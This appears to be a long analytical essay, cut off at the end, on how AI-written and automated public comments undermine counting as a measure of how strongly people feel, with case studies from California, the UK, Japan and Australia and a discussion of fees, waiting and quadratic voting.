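*The Case Against Mass E-mails* (2009), by the political scientist Stuart Shulman, is the best-known argument against easy participation. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, had asked its members to email the EPA about a rule on mercury pollution, using a short letter that they could edit. Shulman examined 1,000 of the longest edited emails, which were the most likely to contain useful material. Very few contained anything new for the EPA to consider, and most repeated a handful of general complaints. He worried that campaign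 groups had an incentive to keep producing such emails because they were a good way to recruit members, and that officials would take public comments less seriously.

In his reply, *Online Political Mobilization from the Advocacy Group's Perspective* (2010), David Karpf argued that mass emails do the same job as earlier postcards and photocopied petitions, so the internet had made little fundamental difference. He also thought it a mistake to judge an email in isolation, because groups use it as a first step before asking people to donate, phone an official or come to a meeting.

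Shulman and Karpf were partly answering different questions. Shulman's evidence shows that the emails were a poor source of facts for people writing a rule, and Karpf's argument doesn't contradict that. Karpf is right that someone who clicks may be deeply committed, but decision-makers can't tell this from the click, because clicking takes the same few seconds for someone who will soon forget about mercury.

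The group organizing an email campaign often knows which members are committed. It can see that one member opened a single email and that another has also donated twice and driven to a hearing. Officials receive identical messages from both. To learn how much the writers care, officials would do better to ask how many of them did more than send an email than to count the emails.

### Demand for government services since ChatGPT

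Public comments are only one way people write to governments. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs of AI use across many channels, including courts, benefit claims, complaints and freedom of information requests. They define agentic flooding as what happens when AI tools cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service and the surge strains that service.

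Even a small saving in effort can lead people to make more requests. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33 per cent after it introduced an app for requesting services such as repairs. An official who judged residents' concern about potholes by the number of reports would have concluded that it had risen by a third, although the main change was that people could report potholes through an app.

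The search for AI-related surges covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government. For each combination, such as health services in France, a language model with web access suggested services that might be affected, for a total of 2,288 candidates. A person removed some, and language models researched and reviewed the remaining 2,210. One of the researchers checked every recommendation to accept or reject a case.

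A service entered the dataset only if it met three conditions. AI had to be able to make requests easier in a specific way, such as by drafting a complaint. Evidence beyond an upward trend had to show that demand had changed accordingly. And the government body itself or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had to attribute the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials themselves attributed the change to AI in 58 of them.

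| What changed | Cases | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| More requests | 50 | 60% |
| Longer or otherwise more complex requests | 76 | 90% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

In 87 per cent of cases, the cause appeared to be people using AI to write sophisticated text with little effort and then submitting it themselves. In one case, in the German social courts, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of AI agents using government websites on their own. Most of the people involved were ordinary users acting in good faith, though a few cases were organised campaigns, including bulk challenges to other people's voter registrations.

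About a quarter of the cases came from channels such as public consultations and information requests. They include comments on local planning in the UK, Japan's national energy plan and the environmental effects of projects in Germany. German and Japanese authorities dismissed some of these responses in batches. This reduced the strain on the authorities, but it could also discard responses that people had spent hours writing.

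The 84 cases can't show how common flooding is, because the search recorded only positive cases. Dividing 84 by 2,288 would not give the share of services affected. The cases also can't show how much of any surge AI caused. If a government tightens the rules for disability benefits in the same year that claimants start using AI to write appeals, appeals will rise for both reasons, and an official's remark that many of them sound like ChatGPT doesn't show how much each contributed. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT came out.

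Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials and reporters in different countries to have independently blamed AI by mistake. This seems too strong, because the mistakes wouldn't have to be independent. Officials everywhere have read the same news stories about AI and may blame it when their workload grows. The dataset also favours cases where AI left visible traces, since officials can recognise a strange 4,000-page letter more easily than a strange tick in a box.

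AI has probably increased demand for at least some of these services, but the cases don't measure how much the people making requests had at stake. A benefit claimant who appeals for the first time may have been too daunted to appeal before, or she may have little at stake and be appealing because it is now easy.

### The Southern California heating rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted on two rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The district regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules set rising sales targets for electric heating and charged fees on gas appliances. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

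The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times later found that the emails had come through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Klink works alongside lobbyists at California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

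Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints the newspaper's report, claims in its headline that AI wrote the comments and that they swayed the decision. The evidence establishes neither claim. The report itself says it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI for this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial.

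Who drafted the emails matters less than whether the people named on them had agreed to send them. The district's staff found several suspicious signs. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Many came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, though there could be an innocent explanation if the platform forwards messages for its users.

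Staff then contacted 172 of the people named. Five replied: two said they had sent the message, and three knew nothing about it. The district rightly called this inconclusive. Even if the five were a random sample, their replies would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the emails being unauthorised. They probably weren't a random sample, because people who learn that their name was used without permission may be more eager to reply than people who remember sending the email.

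Clevinger's account of the campaign is at least arithmetically plausible. He said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its database, so only about 4 per cent of them would have had to agree to produce 20,000 messages. If he is right, the other 96 per cent did not respond, and the board couldn't see that from its inbox.

The headline's other claim is that the comments swayed the board. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink sells campaigns, so he has a reason to say so. By his count, nearly 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in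 court. The rules would have passed, seven to five, only if two of the seven board members who voted no had switched. The emails may have changed two votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them hadn't written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments against air-quality rules. Those comments had come through a different platform, Speak4. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had given $150,000 to a group involved in the dispute over the rules, and that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying them.

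### The UK vaping consultation

The UK case involves much clearer evidence of automation and weaker evidence of AI. From October to December 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on plans to phase out smoking and restrict vaping. According to its official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department received 118,756 responses, identified 90,835 of them as the work of bots (automated programs), and analysed the other 27,921.

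Officials recognised the bots because their answers did not fit the order in which the online form presents questions to a person. Many responses were also identical and arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses.

Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the bots had answered, and published their findings in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports in its account of the paper that all the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that all but two answered the same three questions. More than 99.9 per cent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

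The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes what it calls the first documented case of such interference in public health policy. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but once the bot responses were excluded, 79.6 per cent supported them.

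Some news reports, including Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (2026), attributed the responses to AI bots. The published evidence doesn't show that a language model was involved. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could have written one twenty years earlier. Maani and Gilmore described the responses as automated but didn't say what technology had produced them. They couldn't tell who was responsible, but thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign.

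Outsiders also couldn't check whether the department had flagged real people by mistake, because it refused to release the technical data behind its classification. The pattern of answers makes a large error unlikely, though, since tens of thousands of people filling in a long form would hardly all skip the same questions.

A department spokesperson said that its controls had worked, and in this case they did, but the operation was crude. Someone using a language model could fill in a few of the form's 27 text boxes differently each time, vary the other answers and spread the responses over the eight weeks. Maani pointed out that nobody would know about a campaign that escaped detection.

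Organised campaigns had already overwhelmed UK tobacco consultations. When an earlier government consulted on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses (more than 99 per cent) came from campaigns. Real people may have sent the campaign responses, but only 2,444 responses came from outside a campaign.

Even with the bots removed, the consultation didn't measure public opinion. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48 per cent of the individuals who responded but about 26 per cent of the population. Some of the remaining responses came from vape retailers, who had a great deal at stake, and the department hadn't asked people whether they had links to the vaping industry. The 79.6 per cent describes people who chose to fill in a long online form, and we can't tell from it which of them would have been upset if the decision had gone against them.

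### Whether officials can recognise AI-written letters

If officials could tell which letters came from AI, they could at least decide how to treat them. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on six political issues to more than 7,000 US state legislators, an experiment they describe in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the others.

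Legislators' offices answered 17.3 per cent of the emails written by students and 15.4 per cent of those written by GPT-3. If staff had recognised the AI emails and thrown them away, the gap would have been far larger. The small gap was probably due to GPT-3 sometimes writing awkwardly, a problem that current models have largely overcome.

The experiment measured replies, which are an imperfect guide to influence. An office may send a polite answer to every constituent and ignore the views expressed. It may also answer an email because staff think a real person wrote it, or to avoid offending a voter. So the results show that AI letters can get replies, but we can't infer from them how strongly staff thought the writers felt.

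In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested a public consultation on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. He used GPT-2, an older language model, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them automatically to a federal website. The website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments on the plan. Weiss then told officials what he had done so that they could remove the comments. When he asked people recruited online to tell real comments from generated ones, they were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

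Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated. Such systems would target the wrong thing. Even a perfect filter would reject a sincere letter from a nurse who had asked an AI assistant to tidy up her English, and it would accept a letter that a campaigner had typed by hand and sent in a stranger's name.

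Even without a filter, general suspicion could do similar harm. On Freelancer.com, employers gave less weight to tailored letters after the site introduced its AI writing tool, even when the applicant hadn't used it. If officials react the same way, people who write their own letters will lose influence too.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Agencies must give reasons for their rules, and Lee notes that this may be difficult when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

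Sorting comments by whether they support or oppose a proposal pushes officials back towards treating them as votes. A mother whose child has a rare reaction to a vaccine and a man who dislikes government in general may both be recorded as "opposes". The tool keeps only the stated position, which is the easiest part of a comment to fake, and drops the details that might have shown how much was at stake for each person.

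### What a count can still establish

A count can still show that at least a certain number of people hold a view if somebody checks who sent the messages. If the South Coast district had picked 172 of the 20,000 emails at random and reached every person named, and 69 of them (40 per cent) had confirmed their message, it could have estimated that about 8,000 of the emails were genuine. It could also have been fairly confident that the true number was between 6,500 and 9,500. Such checks depend on getting replies, and the district's real attempt failed for lack of them.

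Eight thousand genuine objectors would show that the opposition wasn't invented. But they would be less than 0.05 per cent of the district's population, so the board could learn almost nothing from them about what most residents wanted. To compare the two sides, the board would also need to know how many people each campaign had approached. If one side gets 8,000 messages by contacting 500,000 people and the other gets 2,000 by contacting 10,000, the second side's audience is more responsive.

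A change in the number of comments or signatures is informative only if taking part stays about equally easy. If monthly complaints about a developer's model rise from 300 to 900 after it changes a rule, the developer has reason to look at the rule. But if a popular AI assistant began offering to file complaints that same month, that could also explain the rise. The developer can then compare complaints about this rule with complaints about others. If only complaints about this rule rose, the increase is more likely to reflect the rule change.

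Sometimes the contents of a few messages matter more than the total number. If a developer lets its model answer questions about where private individuals live, and 30 people can show that a former partner used it to find them, the developer knows about a serious harm, whether or not an AI assistant helped them describe it. Another 10,000 letters making the same general objection would add little. Judging messages by their contents is close to what US law already requires of agencies, and it holds up better than counting when messages take little effort to write, as long as somebody checks the facts.

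But it works best for harms that people can document. Many preferences about how an AI model should behave, such as whether it should joke about religion, have no such evidence behind them. For those, the number of messages might show that some people object, but a developer would need to see what they were willing to give up to learn how much they minded. About 250 people joined the South Coast board's meeting in June 2025, online or in person, to speak for or against the heating rules. That was far fewer than the 20,000 names on the emails, but each of them had given up part of a day.

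## Making participation costly again

The 250 people at the South Coast hearing gave up part of a day, which no AI assistant could have done for them. An organiser who wants that kind of evidence could deliberately make taking part require time or effort. How much this would reveal depends on whether people have to make the effort themselves, because an assistant can take over some kinds of effort and not others.

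### Which costs an assistant can take over

Of the kinds of effort a consultation could require, computing work is the easiest to delegate. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have their computer solve a moderately hard puzzle. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, somebody who sends five emails a day won't notice, but a spammer with a million messages needs about 116 days of computing. A consultation website could use the same puzzle to slow down bulk submissions. Solving it wouldn't show how strongly someone holds a preference, though, because their computer does all the work. It also wouldn't stop a determined spammer, who could rent processors at five cents an hour and solve a million puzzles for about $140.

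An assistant with a payment card can pay a fee, but the money still comes from somebody. If the fee is $20, the organiser learns that a comment was worth at least that much to whoever paid, who may not be the person named on it. That fee would have added $170 million to the cost of the broadband industry's 8.5 million comments against net neutrality, which would probably have ended that campaign. But it would add only $20,000 to a campaign of 1,000 comments, which a company with a lot at stake could easily afford.

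An organiser could require a $20 deposit from each sender and return it after confirming that the sender is a real person taking part only once. Someone who invented 100,000 people would lose $2 million, while a genuine sender would only go without $20 for a few weeks. Because genuine senders lose so little, people who barely care will pay the deposit almost as readily as people who are desperate, so it is a poor measure of how strongly they feel. It can also exclude someone with $15 in her account, even if she would get the money back soon.

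Waiting works only if a person has to do it. An assistant can wait in an online queue all week, but as Schmitz and colleagues point out, it can't attend an appointment in person. The organiser also has to check names at the door, or a wealthy participant could pay somebody else to wait. Some institutions already use waiting to reach decisions, including the juries and papal conclaves that Kwiek (2017) mentions in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*. They vote repeatedly until enough members agree, and each extra round takes time, so members who care less have more reason to give way.

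An organiser could also have people write their comments under supervision, as in an exam. Participants could still memorise arguments suggested by an AI assistant, but they would have to come and write them down themselves. But supervision brings back the differences in writing effort that AI had reduced, so a longer comment may only reflect more practice at writing. To learn how strongly people feel, the organiser would do better to let them dictate a few sentences in any language and treat their attendance as the evidence.

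### When the evidence is worth the effort

Time that people spend waiting is gone, so what the organiser learns has to be worth more than the time. Take the 100 people deciding whether a model should answer questions about private individuals, where answering benefits each of the 51 supporters by 1 unit. The developer will follow the majority unless all 49 objectors come to a meeting, and coming costs each of them 1.05 units. (One objector with flu would spoil this arrangement, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

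An objector with less than 1.05 units at stake won't come. So if all 49 appear, answering would cost them at least 49 × 1.05 = 51.45 units in total. That is slightly more than the supporters would gain, and the developer can be confident that refusing is the utilitarian choice. Whether the meeting was worth holding is another matter:

| Each objector's loss if the model answers | Benefit of refusing instead of answering | Cost of attending | Net result |
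|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 245 − 51 = 194 | 51.45 | 142.55 better |
| 2 units | 98 − 51 = 47 | 51.45 | 4.45 worse |

In the second case, the developer makes the right choice, but the group would have been better off with a plain vote, even though it would have led to the wrong choice. The meeting is worth holding only if each objector would lose more than about 2.1 units, but the developer has to decide whether to hold it before knowing how much they would lose.

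Economists first studied this problem for scarce goods, such as concert tickets that go to whoever queues longest. If fans all want the tickets about equally, a lottery is better than a queue, because everyone in the queue loses a night's sleep and queuing hardly changes who benefits. Kwiek extends this work, including papers by Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) and Condorelli (2012), to votes between two options. His organiser can impose penalties on voters, such as idle waiting, push-ups or electric shocks.

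Let x be the largest penalty a voter would bear to get her way. Let F(x) be the share of voters with an intensity below x, and let f(x) be the density of voters at x. If everyone minds the penalty equally, the best rule depends on

H(x) = (1 − F(x)) / f(x)

H(x) is the weight that a voter's intensity should receive after allowing for the cost of getting people to report honestly.

1. A voter could always pretend to care slightly less than she does. An honest system must leave her at least as well off as if she had pretended.
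2. This fixes how her net gain grows with x: it rises at a rate equal to her chance of winning.
3. Averaged over all voters, the total net gain is then the chance of winning times H(x), whereas a calculation that ignored penalties would use the chance of winning times x.

If H rises with x, people who care more deserve extra weight even after accounting for the penalties, so the organiser should use penalties. If H falls as x rises, it would be better in theory to give people less influence the more they care, but no rule can do that and still get honest answers, because people would pretend to care less. The best option is then a simple majority vote without penalties, which weights everyone equally.

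If intensities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(x) = x and f(x) = 1, so H(x) = 1 − x. This falls as x rises, so penalties aren't worthwhile. In another population, the share of people with an intensity above x might be 1/(1 + x)². Half of them would have an intensity below 0.41, but one in a hundred would have an intensity above 9. In this case H(x) = (1 + x)/2, which rises with x, so penalties are worthwhile on average.

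In the second population, the best rule adds up H(x) on each side. If one voter with an intensity of 10 opposes two voters with intensities of 1 and 2, her weight is 5.5 and theirs is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so she wins. Her penalty is the lowest intensity at which she would still have won, which is 4, since (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. She gains 10 − 4 = 6 units, while the other two would have gained 3 units in total from a majority vote. The losers receive no penalty.

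Kwiek knows of no committee that uses a rule like this. He also tests a more familiar rule, a fixed cost of voting, in a committee of seven. He sets the cost so that members abstain if their intensity is below 0.3 times the average. The fixed cost does better than a free majority vote only if intensities are unequal enough, and it never does as well as the best rule.

Penalties probably suit questions about private individuals, because most people would hardly notice the model's policy but a few could be in danger. A free vote is likely to be better for questions that nearly everyone cares about a little, such as whether the model should use bullet points.

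A fee has an advantage over waiting because someone else can use the money. Kwiek notes that returning it to the participants would ruin their incentives, but it could go to outsiders with no stake in the decision, such as a charity. If only a fraction λ of the penalty is wasted, the weight becomes λH(x) + (1 − λ)x. For the evenly spread population, this equals λ + (1 − 2λ)x, which rises with x if less than half of the penalty is wasted.

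The same formula covers delegates. If one neighbour spends an afternoon at a meeting on behalf of ten households that care equally, only one household loses an afternoon, so λ is 0.1. Penalties are therefore easier to justify for delegates than for people who speak only for themselves.

### Counting the people who take part

Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear Voting Rules*, ask how an organiser should count votes when participation is costly and people may abstain. They look for the rule that produces the most total benefit after subtracting those costs. For a choice between a reform and the status quo, with the status quo as the default, the best rule has this form: adopt the reform if

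a × (votes for reform) − b × (votes for the status quo) ≥ t

The weights a and b apply to the options, so two people who vote for the same option count equally. The threshold t keeps the default in place when too few people ask for a change. In one example with 15 people, the only optimal rule is to adopt the reform if it gets at least two more votes than the status quo.

In other cases b is zero, so the organiser counts only votes for the reform, much as a petition does. Grüner and Tröger show that this can be the best rule even when both sides are equally likely to have any given intensity. One attraction is that supporters of the status quo needn't make the effort to vote. Ordinary quorum rules, which require both a minimum turnout and a majority, usually don't fit the formula and are not optimal.

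Grüner and Tröger also find that voluntary voting is better than compulsory voting when the cost of voting is small and the organiser has set the majority threshold to reflect the average strength of preference on each side. Voluntary voting lets people with little at stake stay at home. This supports letting people abstain when voting already has a cost, but it doesn't show that an organiser should add a cost where there was none.

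### A fee or a wait for people who care equally

Kwiek's x is how much of a penalty someone would bear, so it depends both on how much she cares and on how much she minds the penalty. Suppose four people would each lose 5 units if the model answered questions about private individuals, and a comment has a one in ten chance of preventing this. Commenting is then worth half a unit to each of them. An extra dollar is worth 0.1 units to the two poorer people and 0.01 units to the two richer ones.

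| | Cost of a $20 fee | Cost of a two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner who would lose $30 in wages | 2 units | 3 units |
| Pensioner with free afternoons | 2 units | 0.3 units |
| Manager who can work while she waits | 0.2 units | 0.3 units |
| Lawyer who would lose $600 in fees | 0.2 units | 6 units |

Only the manager and the lawyer comment when there is a fee, and only the pensioner and the manager comment when there is a wait. The manager comments in both cases and the cleaner in neither, although the wait looks fairer because one poorer and one richer person take part. The cleaner would pay the fee only if she had more than 20 units at stake, while 2 units would be enough for the manager.

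The organiser could scale the fee to income, charging the first two people $2 and the others $20, so that everyone gives up 0.2 units. This would solve the problem if the organiser knew their incomes. But finding and sending a payslip may be more trouble than paying the $2, and if the organiser doesn't ask for one, everyone can claim the lower rate. Refunding the fee to poorer people afterwards helps only those who can spare $20 in the meantime.

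Letting people choose between paying and waiting is better. The pensioner would wait, the manager and the lawyer would pay, and all three would comment. The cleaner still wouldn't comment, because she is short of both money and time.

Another possibility is to look for a cost that least burdens the people with the most at stake. Kwiek gives an example in which a simple majority vote is best if everyone minds the penalty equally, but some use of penalties is better if the people who care most mind it least. Many obvious choices burden those people most. An evening meeting about how a model should talk to children is hardest to attend for parents who can't find a babysitter, and a woman hiding from her former husband may be afraid to attend any public meeting.

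### How governments have responded to AI-driven surges

Governments that make participation harder are usually trying to reduce their workload, not to measure how much people care. In Schmitz and colleagues' dataset, governments had added friction in 14 of the 84 cases. In 21 cases they had introduced AI tools of their own, for example to summarise the sentiment of planning comments, and in 13 they had made small changes to the service's design. Schmitz and colleagues say the responses appear effective so far, but they did not measure this.

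Australia came close to charging for freedom of information requests. According to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, part of a committee report on the bill, participants expected a fee of about A$50, similar to the A$30 to A$57.65 that most states and territories charge. Requests for one's own personal information, 74 per cent of the total in 2024–25, would have stayed free. The Attorney-General said the fee would deter frivolous requests. Her department said some agencies were receiving requests written with AI, which were often long and hard to understand.

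A flat fee would do little to discourage long requests. It might even make them longer, since an applicant who pays A$50 per request has a reason to ask for everything at once. This is a serious weakness because most of the surges Schmitz and colleagues found involved longer or more complex requests.

Critics also told the committee that the fee would stop the wrong people. Foreign governments and large businesses could easily afford it, but a small news outlet might make hundreds of requests a year, and 200 requests would cost A$10,000. The bill provided for waivers for people in financial hardship, but one witness, Jack Davenport, objected that applying for a waiver was "yet another burden".

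Schmitz and colleagues at one point describe the fees as reintroduced, but the bill never became law. The House of Representatives passed it in November 2025, and the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026. Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) lists its status as "Not Proceeding". InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to staunch opposition. Justice and Equity Centre's *The Albanese Government kills off its own FOI secrecy bill*, a statement by groups that had campaigned against the bill, adds that Liberals, Greens and independents had planned to defeat it the following week.

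Freedom-of-information requests can be expensive even without an application fee. Patrick (2026), in *FOI. Train wreck. Who has $20k to pay for public information?*, complains of a A$20,000 cost that remained after he won his dispute with the government. In October 2026, The Point's *‘Financial coercion’* reported that crossbench members of parliament were pushing to stop the government using legal costs to deter requests.

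Japan's response was more improvised. When the government consulted the public on its energy plan, 46 people sent 3,940 comments, about 10 per cent of the total, according to a newspaper report translated in Scrapbox's *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025). The economy ministry suspected these people of using AI. Schmitz and colleagues report that the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

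The 46 people sent an average of 86 comments each, but they weren't necessarily abusing the system, because the online form encouraged multiple submissions. Kiko Network (2025), a Japanese climate group, had told its readers that the form accepted only one opinion at a time, that people could submit several, and that giving a name was optional. Because names were optional, it was also hard to tell how many people were behind the comments.

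IP blocking is quick to introduce but imprecise. People in the same library or office often share an address, so one prolific commenter could get the others blocked. Someone with a little technical knowledge can also switch to a new address in seconds. A limit on submissions per verified person would be more accurate. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity checks into the most exposed services before a surge arrives.

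The Netherlands introduced a more targeted kind of friction for objections to property valuations. A reform stopped intermediary companies from collecting fees on certain requests. This reduced their incentive to file objections in bulk, and the reform did not charge residents who objected themselves.

Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction most deters people who are poor, less confident with technology or otherwise vulnerable. They expect governments to use it anyway, because it may be the only response they can introduce in time when a surge arrives. Some kinds of friction will also stop working as AI improves. For example, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots are no longer reliable. A government that keeps making them harder could end up turning away people with poor eyesight while letting AI agents through.

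### Charging for feedback on an AI model

Suppose an AI developer charges $10 to comment on whether its model should answer questions about private individuals, and gives the money to charity. A company that sells a people-finding service built on the model might earn an extra $50,000 a year if the model answers them. It could cover the fee for 20 employees for $200. A subscriber who already pays $20 a month has a card on file and can comment with a click.

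The woman hiding from her former husband may never have used the model. To object, she would have to learn about the consultation, create an account and enter a bank card in her own name, the sort of information she is trying to keep private. Even if she could easily afford the $10, commenting would be harder and riskier for her than for the subscriber.

Replacing the fee with a task inside the app wouldn't help much. Someone who has the app open all day can easily fit in a fifteen-minute questionnaire, and someone who depends on the model for work has a reason to complete it. Charging people in usage credits would favour those with credits to spare. In each case, the developer would mostly learn how much its customers value its product.

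When a developer is deciding whether to withdraw an old model, the people who would lose most are the ones using it, and charging a fee to express a preference could help separate devoted users from those who are mildly disappointed. For rules that also affect people who aren't customers, a small refundable deposit could discourage fake submissions, but the developer should not treat the number of people who lodge it as a measure of how strongly people feel.

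Comparisons within the same group are more reliable than comparisons between groups. If three times as many of the same subscribers would pay $10 to comment on medical advice as on the model's sense of humour, their incomes and payment cards can't explain the difference. The developer could make similar comparisons for people who can't afford a fee by giving everyone the same number of credits and seeing where they spend them.

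## How limited vote budgets make people reveal what matters most

An AI assistant can fill in a whole ballot in a second, but each credit it uses on a question about privacy leaves its user with one fewer for the question about medical advice. Even when expressing a preference takes no effort, it means giving up influence over something else. How much people reveal by making this trade-off depends on how many credits each extra vote takes.

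### Why each vote costs more than the last

In quadratic voting, casting one vote on an issue takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9 and four take 16. The second vote therefore takes 3 more credits, the third another 5 and the fourth another 7.

Suppose each additional vote has a one in ten chance of changing the result. If winning is worth 60 credits to a woman, each vote is worth 6 credits to her, so she buys three votes but not a fourth. If winning is worth 20 credits to a man, each vote is worth 2 credits to him, so he buys only one. She cares three times as much about winning as he does, and she casts three times as many votes.

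More generally, let v be the value of winning and P the pivotal probability. Buying x votes brings an expected gain of v × P × x and costs x². As x grows, the gain rises at a rate of v × P and the cost rises at a rate of 2x. A voter does best to keep buying until the two rates are equal:

v × P = 2x, so x = (P / 2) × v

If P is the same for everyone, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to v.

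Suppose 60 people favour a rule with an intensity of 1, and 40 oppose it with an intensity of 3. If each supporter buys one vote and each opponent buys three, the rule loses by 120 votes to 60. These totals equal the harm and benefit the rule would cause, respectively. Under a headcount, the rule would have passed by 60 to 40.

A fixed price per vote doesn't work. If every vote costs 3 credits and is worth 2 credits to a supporter and 6 to an opponent, the supporters buy none. The opponents keep buying as long as another vote has the same chance of changing the result, so they would win even if there were only two of them. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, call this dictatorship by the most intense voter. They prove that only a quadratic price gives more votes to the option with the larger total value in every population, provided that everyone sees the same chance of another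 vote changing the result.

The table compares several prices, counting the votes of a person with an intensity of 1 as one vote:

| Price of x votes | Votes from a person with intensity 3 | 60 mild against 40 intense | 80 mild against 20 intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 9 | 60 to 360 | 80 to 180 |
| x² | 3 | 60 to 120 | 80 to 60 |
| x³ | 1.7 | 60 to 69 | 80 to 35 |
| One vote each | 1 | 60 to 40 | 80 to 20 |

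Only the quadratic row matches the true totals. When the budget used per extra vote rises more slowly, the 20 people with intense preferences beat 80 others who together have more at stake. When everyone has one vote, the 40 people with intense preferences lose even though the true totals favor them.

### Paying with money

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse a version in which people buy votes with dollars. They assume two options and voters who act independently, calculate correctly, and know their own valuations but only the general distribution of other people's. They prove that the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

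The proof is much harder than the derivation above because P is not quite the same for everyone. When most of the total value is on one side, that side buys just enough votes in equilibrium to deter all but the most extreme opponents. If the result were certain, nobody would buy votes, and one determined opponent could then buy the election for very little. An extremist can still overturn the result, but the chance that the population contains one is roughly inversely proportional to the population's size. Everyone else buys votes very nearly in proportion to value.

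Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real voters would behave like this. They expect the number of votes people buy to depend mostly on social and psychological forces, not on calculations of how likely those votes are to decide the outcome. If everyone bought one vote out of habit, for instance, the result would be a headcount.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, examines some departures from the theory, using approximations instead of full proofs. When people are unsure how others feel, supporters of the likely loser expect a closer race and buy too many votes. On his scale of inefficiency, 0 per cent means always choosing the better option and 100 per cent means always choosing the worse. In an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, quadratic voting is 4 per cent inefficient and majority voting 47 per cent. But majority voting does slightly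 better than quadratic voting in his examples where intensity is distributed symmetrically between the two sides.

### Objections to buying votes

Even if quadratic voting works as intended, it adds up voters' willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Lalley and Weyl accept that this may make using real money unjust, and cite Ben Laurence and Itai Sher.

Laurence and Sher's first objection is that the richer side can win when the poorer side has more at stake in total. Suppose a rule would benefit 80 poorer people by 1 unit each and harm 20 richer people by 1 unit each, and a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer people. Each richer person then buys ten times as many votes as each poorer person, and the rule loses by 200 to 80. A majority vote would have correctly passed it. The problem disappears if rich and poor people hold the same mix of views equally strongly, because wealth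 then adds equally to both sides.

Laurence and Sher also argue that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions. If everyone were equally wealthy, somebody who bought fewer votes could hardly complain, since she could have bought more. But when some people can't afford to vote, they are close to being excluded. Laurence and Sher compare citizens to joint owners of an object, because one owner doesn't get to decide what happens to it just because he cares about it more.

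One reply is to charge richer people more for votes, for example by setting the price as a share of wealth. This works in Laurence and Sher's model, but somebody has to decide how much a dollar matters at each level of income, and many people would find any wealth test for voting offensive. Defenders of quadratic voting also point out that wealth already buys influence through donations and lobbying, and that purchased votes might replace some of it. Laurence and Sher answer that writing the advantage into the voting rule itself is worse, because it signals to poorer citizens that society doesn't care whether they have an equal say.

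Replacing money with an equal budget of credits seems to answer the objection, and Laurence and Sher consider it promising. People who jointly own several objects can agree that each will have more say over some and less over others without violating anyone's claim.

### Paying with equal credits

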